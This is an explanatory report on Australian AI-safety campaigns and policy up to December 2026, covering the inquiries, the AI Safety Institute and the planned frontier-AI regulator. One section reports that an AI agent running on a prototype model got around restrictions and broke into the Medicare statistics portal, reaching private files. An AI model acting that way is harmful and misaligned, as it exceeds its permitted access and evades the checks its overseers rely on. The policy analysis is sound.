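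These bodies were also active in the 2024 Senate inquiry. Creative organisations made 16 submissions, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*. In its final report, the committee condemned the "unprecedented theft" of creative work by AI developers. Copyright Agency (2024), which represents copyright holders, welcomed the report's recommendations.

Good Ancestors disagrees with some of these groups about copyright. Australian law makes AI companies license material that they may be able to use for free elsewhere, so they train their models overseas. In April 2026, the charity proposed letting them train in Australia if they paid into a government fund for creators, similar to an existing scheme that pays authors when libraries lend their books.

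It supported the proposal with a YouGov poll of 1,511 voters, in which 61% favoured allowing AI training under new arrangements that still support creators. Another 15% wanted to keep the law as it was, according to Good Ancestors' *New polling shows a majority of Australians back copyright reform* (2026). Because the new arrangements included support for creators, the poll doesn't show how many people would accept training without the creators' consent.

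Attracting AI training is a surprising goal for a charity that worries about frontier AI. One supporter, Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, argues that hosting training would give Australia leverage over how AI develops. But a country that depends on AI companies' investment may also hesitate to regulate them. Under the proposal, creators would give up a right to refuse in return for a payment whose size nobody has settled.

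The consumer group CHOICE campaigns on more familiar problems. In March 2024 it called for stronger AI rules, citing its own survey. Three in four people wanted the government to make businesses assess and prevent the risks of AI products before release, according to *4 in 5 people believe businesses should ensure artificial intelligence systems are fair and safe*. CHOICE's petition, *Let's make unfair illegal*, is about business practices such as subscription traps and doesn't mention AI, but a general ban on unfair practices could still cover a company that used AI to manipulate its customers.

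### The joint inquiry of 2026

Campaigners had less than four weeks to respond when parliament set up its joint committee on AI in August 2026. The network AI Safety ANZ organised an online panel to explain the inquiry and help people write submissions, as Good Ancestors had done in 2023. The speakers included Sadler, Grundy, Mark Zirnsak of the Uniting Church, and people from Global Shield and the Gradient Institute, a research group. Sydney AI Safety Space's *Sydney Watch Party* (2026) records that 26 people went to watch the panel together.

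Some people who wrote to the 2024 inquiry continued to press the government. One wrote to it after it responded to the inquiry's report in 2026. *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, by simplythought, welcomed the AI Safety Institute but criticised the government's response for ignoring the two most important categories of risk, including the misuse of highly capable models.

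The petition for a longer inquiry, GetUp's *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), was addressed to Chaney, the committee's only independent, six days before submissions closed. Its author was a different kind of critic, angry about surveillance, data centres and Marles's wish to make Australia a second home for Anthropic. Someone who sees AI mainly as a tool for watching and manipulating people may want strict rules as much as Sadler does, but would probably oppose the data centres that Minderoo's roundtable wanted to attract.

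### Which campaigns mention extinction?

Australian campaigns vary widely in how openly they discuss human extinction:

| Campaign | Main request | Mention of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Australians for AI Safety, 2023 | Recognise catastrophic and existential risks | Central to the letter |
| Australians for AI Safety, 2025 | A safety institute and an AI Act | In the background, behind trust and the economy |
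| Synthetic DNA letter, 2026 | Checks on imported DNA | One supporter mentions human survival |
| PauseAI Australia | A treaty to pause development | Open and prominent |
| Kate Chaney's paper | A safety institute | Last of six risks |
| Minderoo's roundtable | Trust, investment and testing | None |
| Uniting Church postcard | An AI Act and incident reports | None |
| Petition on GetUp's website | A longer inquiry | None |
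| CHOICE's petition | A ban on unfair business practices | None |

The creative workers' letter is about copyright and payment.

Campaigners can sensibly leave extinction out of many of these requests. A minister can order checks on DNA to stop terrorists, and a churchgoer can ask for incident reports because of scams. But a government institute founded to build trust could reasonably spend its whole budget studying deepfakes and biased software, so campaigners who want it to study loss of control would still have to explain why that danger deserves funding.

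## Have the campaigns changed Australian policy?

Campaigners on AI risk probably helped bring about Australia's AI Safety Institute, although the government had already promised other countries it would create one. They couldn't stop the government from dropping its mandatory guardrails in December 2025. In November 2026, the government promised a regulator with powers over the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The plan includes independent evaluation and incident reporting, which campaigners had asked for, but a breach of a government website and public distrust of AI companies probably influenced the plan more than the campaigns did. Parliament hasn't yet passed any of it.

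### From the Seoul summit to the National AI Plan

In May 2024, Australia promised at a summit in Seoul to create an AI safety institute. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, was also developing mandatory guardrails that would have set basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency for organisations that supply or use AI in high-impact settings. That November, the Senate committee on AI recommended going ahead with the guardrails. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) called for a dedicated law that would cover the whole economy and list general-purpose models among high-risk uses. Such a law could have applied both to a biased recruitment tool and to a model that helps someone make a weapon.

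Labor won the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic. The government announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November. It was to open in early 2026, assess advanced AI systems and work alongside existing regulators, according to HSF Kramer's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025).

In December, the National AI Plan dropped the guardrails. The government now said existing laws could adapt to AI. Critics point out in IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that the government's own consultation had found those laws inadequate. In February 2026, the government also abandoned an expert advisory body after spending 15 months and A$200,000 setting it up. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, described that plan as little more than a single dot point.

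The government took 16 months to answer the Senate committee. In its reply, tabled on 1 April 2026, it compared AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies (Australian Government, 2026).

### The change of course in July 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's speech on 15 July 2026 signalled a significant shift, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). He announced an Office of AI in his own department, and Labor confirmed that it would try to legislate national standards for data centres and AI companies. Five days later, ministers published a list of safety priorities that included a duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, AI at work and surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price.

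Parliament set up its joint committee on AI on 20 August. The Liberal Party's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* presents the committee as the opposition's idea. On 12 October, the committee sent the prime minister early advice. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, it recommended audits of leading AI companies by independent experts, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and government monitoring of the risk that someone uses AI to develop biological weapons. It also recommended requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, early access to those models.

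The government announced its plan for a regulator on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- maintain security controls while developing and deploying models
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
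- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new rules as the technology changes

The regulator would enforce these duties with financial penalties, and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

The committee's final report, published in late November, suggests how independent evaluation might work. According to Piper Alderman, evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and companies that train models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes. The report's 46 recommendations also include more money for the Australian institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

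### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent ran on a prototype model still in training. It got around restrictions and entered a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the files did not contain sensitive personal data.

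OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach only in September, in a message to a general email address that staff check once a day. It apologised for the breach and for its response. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the incident was unacceptable and that the company had taken too long to report it.

Several government agencies, led by the prime minister's department, then carried out a rapid review. On 10 November, the government published and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. It kept the full report private, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The review said the government should consider making companies report certain incidents, including misaligned behaviour and intrusions by AI agents, within a fixed time.

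It also suggested a new criminal offence called "failure to prevent", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. A company would commit it if its AI model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew or intended, which is difficult when an AI agent breaks into a computer without an employee telling it to. The proposed offence would instead depend on how careful the company had been.

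Nobody has faced charges over the breach, and it isn't clear that it broke any Australian law. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, asked the federal police about it during the parliamentary inquiry. They replied that they had not received a formal report of a crime or opened an investigation.

### What is law and what is only promised

By early December 2026, Australia had an AI Safety Institute, but the government was still writing the bills to create a regulator and impose duties on frontier AI companies. The timetable seems to have slipped. In October, the government reportedly aimed to introduce the bills by the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. By November, it expected only to publish further details by the end of the year and introduce the bills in 2027.

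The government accepted the rapid review's recommendations, but several of them, including the one on the new criminal offence, require agencies only to "consider" or "explore" a change. The government could study the offence, reject it and still say it had carried out the recommendation.

The plan also leaves the most important definitions open. Piper Alderman notes that the law could identify frontier AI companies by the computing power they use, their models' abilities, their revenue or something else. Depending on the threshold, the law might cover only a handful of American companies or many more. The government still has to decide what counts as an incident, how quickly companies must report one and how large the penalties will be.

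From 10 December 2026, a related rule will require some organisations to disclose their use of automated decisions. That may help someone who wants to know how a company assessed their application, but it doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model.

### What campaigners asked for and what they got

The table compares campaigners' main requests with the government's decisions.

| Request | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
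|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Australians for AI Safety, in 2024 and 2025 | Set up, with A$29.9 million over four years |
| AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Australians for AI Safety, in 2025 | Guardrails dropped; a narrower law for frontier AI companies promised |
| Independent evaluation of models | Good Ancestors | Promised |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Good Ancestors and the Uniting Church | Promised |
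| Screening of imported DNA | Good Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety | Not among the duties announced in November |
| Treaty to pause AI development | PauseAI Australia | Not among the duties announced in November |

Campaigners have therefore obtained one of the six, an institute with no power to punish companies. If parliament passes the promised law in a strong form, they will have three, plus part of the AI Act.

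The new plan is narrower than the guardrails because it covers only frontier AI companies. A bank that uses a biased program to assess loans would have no new duties under it. That may matter little to people who worry mainly about extinction, since the most advanced models are the most likely to escape control or help someone build a biological weapon. The plan is also closer to what Good Ancestors asked for in 2024, but the government may have chosen it because the guardrails met resistance and this version affects fewer Australian businesses.

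When a government does what campaigners asked, that is weak evidence that they influenced it. Governments often have other reasons for such decisions, and campaigners often ask for things that are already likely. The government's decision to drop the guardrails is more informative. Hundreds of experts and other citizens had signed the letter asking Ayres for an AI Act, and polls found that most Australians wanted regulation. But the campaigners' request conflicted with the Productivity Commission's advice to pause work on the guardrails, and the government chose to rely on existing laws.

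### Did campaigners bring about the institute?

Campaigners had been asking the government for a safety institute since at least 2024, and they claim some credit for it. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) quotes Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors as saying the institute "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs.

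Emails show how close Good Ancestors was to the government by then. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released its correspondence with the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, under freedom of information law:

| Date in November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | Good Ancestors and the US group CivAI demonstrated AI misuse at Parliament House, and Charlton attended |
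| 17 | The charity asked for the institute and incident reporting to be in the National AI Plan |
| 20 | The charity met Charlton's office, then emailed a proposal for the institute and a brief on synthetic DNA |
| 24 | An adviser asked for a call, and within three hours the charity supplied a quote praising the institute |
| 25 | The government announced the institute |

The proposal of 20 November probably didn't cause the announcement five days later, because ministers would normally need longer to approve and fund a new institute. But Good Ancestors had written the proposal with the Gradient Institute about a year earlier, so its ideas could already have reached the government. Good Ancestors was still asking for the new institute on 17 November, so it apparently didn't know an announcement was coming.

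The quote shows that Charlton's office was working with the charity on how to present the decision. A nearly identical quote appeared under Sadler's name in the campaigners' press release the next day. An office that wants an organisation's approval has a reason to listen to that organisation, but a quote supplied the day before the announcement can't have influenced the decision.

Companies had similar access. In August 2025, OpenAI offered Ayres's office a confidential briefing and a chance for the minister to comment in its press release, according to other emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The office said journalists could contact it directly. Friendly email exchanges are therefore a normal part of lobbying and do not show that either organisation changed the government's mind.

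The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, and the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia had also called for an institute. The main alternative explanation is the Seoul commitment. The other countries that signed it created institutes without pressure from Australian campaigners, and Australia would probably have done so eventually. But it had delayed for 18 months by the time of the announcement, and campaigners kept reminding ministers that they had broken a promise. This pressure may well have made the institute arrive sooner.

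The advice ministers received before they decided would best settle the question. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) deals with how to set up the institute. It asked ministers to note the department's approach by 8 December 2025, two weeks after the announcement, so it isn't that advice. An earlier paper would support the campaigners' claim if it named public submissions or the experts' letter as a reason to act, and weaken it if it mentioned only Seoul and Australia's allies.

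### Why did the government decide to regulate?

In April 2026, the government was still relying on existing laws, but by 15 July it planned to legislate. Anything that became known after that can't explain the change, although it may have shaped the regulator the government announced in November.

| Possible cause | When it became known | Before the July speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media age limit | In force from December 2025 | Yes |
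| Campaigners' letter on synthetic DNA | 4 May 2026 | Yes |
| AI security pact with Britain | 25 May 2026 | Yes |
| Allied cyber agencies' warning | 22 June 2026 | Yes |
| Medicare portal breach | September 2026 | No |
| Warnings from people at AI companies | September 2026 | No |
| US midterm elections | November 2026 | No |

Opposition to data centres and to the use of creative work without payment built up gradually, so timing can't rule it in or out.

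Ministers gave the breach as their main reason for acting in November. The Associated Press report on Boston 25 News describes the regulator as a response to the breach, and several details of the plan fit that account. For example, OpenAI took months to report the breach, and the plan requires rapid notification. But although the break-in happened four weeks before Albanese's speech, the government didn't learn of it until September, so it cannot explain the decision to legislate. A draft of the standards from August would show how much the breach added. If that draft already included a regulator and incident reports, the breach mainly gave ministers a good example to use in public.

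Australia's security commitments better explain the timing of the July speech. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), which announced the pact with Britain, cites British research showing that advanced AI was rapidly getting better at complex cyberattacks. Four weeks later, Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) that AI was speeding up attacks, so assumptions about cyber risk could be out of date within months. They told leaders to act immediately. Neither statement required Australia to regulate AI companies, and both concerned security rather than a breach of consumers' rights. Records from the prime minister's department could show whether the statements influenced the speech.

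The September warnings that AI might escape control or kill everyone seem to have had little direct effect. If they had been important, ministers might have said so, or proposed limits on how powerful AI models can become. Instead, ministers spoke in November about hacking, serious risks and public confidence, and none of the six duties would stop a company from building a more powerful model. But the warnings came out in the same month as news of the breach, and could have made it more alarming even if nobody mentioned them later.

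Albanese has been more open about public distrust. Asked about the US midterms, in which opposition to data centres helped some candidates, he said they reflected his July argument that AI companies would lack community support without "social licence", meaning public acceptance of what they do. The government is encouraging companies to build data centres and train AI models in Australia, so it has a practical reason to reassure people who dislike them. Its standards will cover data centres as well as AI models. Polls or focus groups that the government commissioned before July would show whether voters' complaints about power, water and copyright prompted the change.

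Public opinion may have mattered most through this kind of distrust. A prime minister worried about social licence is responding to the majority of Australians who are wary of AI. Most of those people are thinking of jobs, scams or privacy, though, so this is not the same as success for campaigners on extinction.

Creative workers may have had more success than the AI safety groups. Labor says it won't weaken copyright law to encourage AI training, and the joint committee wants AI companies to pay for Australian work. But the creative industries were mostly defending an existing law, which is easier than getting a new one. They could still lose some control, since the government has considered changes that would compensate at least some copyright holders when companies train on their work. Senator David Pocock argued in a dissenting report that AI companies should have to seek permission.

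The social media age limit gave Albanese a model. Since December 2025, Australia's online safety regulator has enforced a ban on accounts for children under 16 on popular platforms. In the July speech, which GetUp quotes, Albanese asked his audience to imagine that the world had acted on social media a decade earlier, and said Australia had the same opportunity with AI. The speech is direct evidence that the comparison influenced how he justified the plan, but historians would need evidence that officials used the regulator as a template to show that it also influenced the decision.

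The emails with Charlton's office contain no clear sign that Good Ancestors caused the July change. In the preceding months, the charity and the office mainly discussed copyright and data centres. In March, before a visit by Anthropic, the charity sent a brief favouring a deal to let AI companies train in Australia. The charity admitted that this was "slightly uncomfortable" for a group that usually wanted more regulation of the industry. In May, Charlton's office introduced the charity to the attorney-general's staff so it could explain its copyright proposal. These emails cover only one office, and the charity may have discussed regulation with others.

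### Borrowed wording

Campaigners could have influenced the government's plan through the joint committee, if the committee took its ideas from their submissions. According to Piper Alderman, each of the six duties in the government's announcement corresponds to a recommendation in the committee's letter of 12 October. The government says its plan is "aligned" with the committee's advice.

But the government may have influenced the committee, rather than the other way around. Pocock said the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. A marked-up copy seen by the news agency AAP includes suggestions from a senior adviser, who wrote "fine" next to some of the content, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Pocock worried that the committee's work was serving a political purpose. Jo Briskey, its Labor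 chair, and Jonno Duniam, her Liberal co-chair, insisted it was working independently.

The adviser's notes don't prove that the committee changed anything, and Pocock said the chair had no time to consider changes. But the notes suggest that the government knew what was in the letter before it was public, so the match between the letter and the November plan is poor evidence that the committee persuaded the government.

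Some campaigners also used wording similar to the plan's. In a submission published by the Department of Home Affairs, Good Ancestors argued that operators of critical infrastructure can't judge an AI product's risks without a safety framework, a description of the system or the results of independent evaluation. The November plan requires published frameworks and independent evaluation. But legislators in New York had already proposed similar duties, and many AI companies use the same terms, so the government could have found them elsewhere.

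Synthetic DNA is a better test because Good Ancestors made an unusual and specific request. On 20 November 2025, it offered Charlton's office a sentence for the National AI Plan stating that Australia now required safety screening of all imported synthetic DNA. An adviser replied within an hour that the office had followed up with the department.

The government didn't adopt the change, even though it needed no new law and an official had passed on Good Ancestors' request within an hour. The charity was pleased that the plan mentioned a group of agencies that works on AI and synthetic biology, but that group already existed when the charity sent its sentence. Campaigners were still asking for the change in their May 2026 open letter to the agriculture minister. The joint committee later recommended monitoring AI's role in biological weapons, a much weaker measure.

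A citation in the committee's final report would be better evidence of influence than similar wording. If the committee cited Good Ancestors next to a recommendation that differed from the government's earlier position, the charity probably contributed to that recommendation. A citation would be much weaker evidence if ministers had already announced the measure, and the government had promised the regulator before the report came out.

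### Is the new plan coherent and well funded?

The critics who wrote for IDM welcomed the government's renewed interest in July but called its priorities incoherent. Most were promises it had already delayed for months or years. In 2024, the attorney-general had committed to consulting on privacy reform. In July 2023, a public inquiry had recommended rules on automated decisions after Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money many people didn't owe. Treasury had found only nine months earlier that consumer law could largely cope with AI.

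The critics also doubted that these issues all belonged under "AI safety". A law against surveillance pricing could be worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop a model from helping someone make a virus. The November plan partly addresses this criticism by giving frontier AI a separate set of duties and a regulator to enforce them. It doesn't set out how the regulator will work with the Office of AI, the institute and existing regulators.

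The institute's A$29.9 million over four years is about A$7.5 million a year. That is less than the lowest cost Good Ancestors had given the Treasury, and low enough to put off more than half of the potential recruits in the charity's survey. Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its £66 million a year is nearly 18 times as much, at about two Australian dollars to the pound, or roughly seven times as much per head of population.

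A small institute might still be useful if it specialised or relied on tests by larger ones overseas. But under the November plan, it has to support a regulator as well as assess models. The Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified people would come from and how anyone would know they could do the job. The committee recommended more funding, which suggests its members saw a problem too.

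Other critics wanted the government to get more for Australia out of the AI boom. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* said the committee had recognised the need for public computing infrastructure but hadn't found a way to pay for it. The Academy proposed a levy of 2.5% on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators.

### What industry objects to

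Industry has objected more clearly to broad AI laws than to the new duties for frontier companies. In 2025, a US technology association complained about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI, according to The Strategist. The Productivity Commission, which is not an industry body, made a similar argument in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade and warned that badly designed rules could reduce the gain. It said governments should use existing laws where possible and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

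This is a stronger objection to the guardrails than to the November plan. Many Australian businesses would have had to work out whether the guardrails applied to them, while the plan's new duties would fall on a few companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff. The conditions for the Commission's "last resort" may also have been met, because OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach and the absence of a police investigation suggest that existing laws did not deal with the incident well.

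Frontier AI companies have legitimate worries about evaluation. An outside tester with an employee's access could see trade secrets, and someone who steals a model could use it without any safeguards. Companies may also hesitate to report an incident if the government can use the information to punish them. The joint committee would stop regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies have to disclose, though regulators could still investigate independently. The rapid review recommended looking at similar protection. If the protection is too broad, a company could avoid punishment for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

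Australia also has limited power over companies based overseas. The government wants more AI training to happen in Australia, partly because it expects this to give authorities more access and influence. The committee heard that foreign governments and suppliers can restrict access to advanced models, even for close allies. A company that found Australia's rules too expensive could release its models there late or not at all, and Australian businesses would then ask the government to relax the rules.

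Reactions to the committee's final report were mostly friendly. Several technology executives called it a solid start if the government acts on it, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. Companies can easily support safety standards before anyone has decided who must follow them or how much a breach will cost. Stronger opposition is more likely in 2027, when the bill sets out those details and companies can lobby over each clause.
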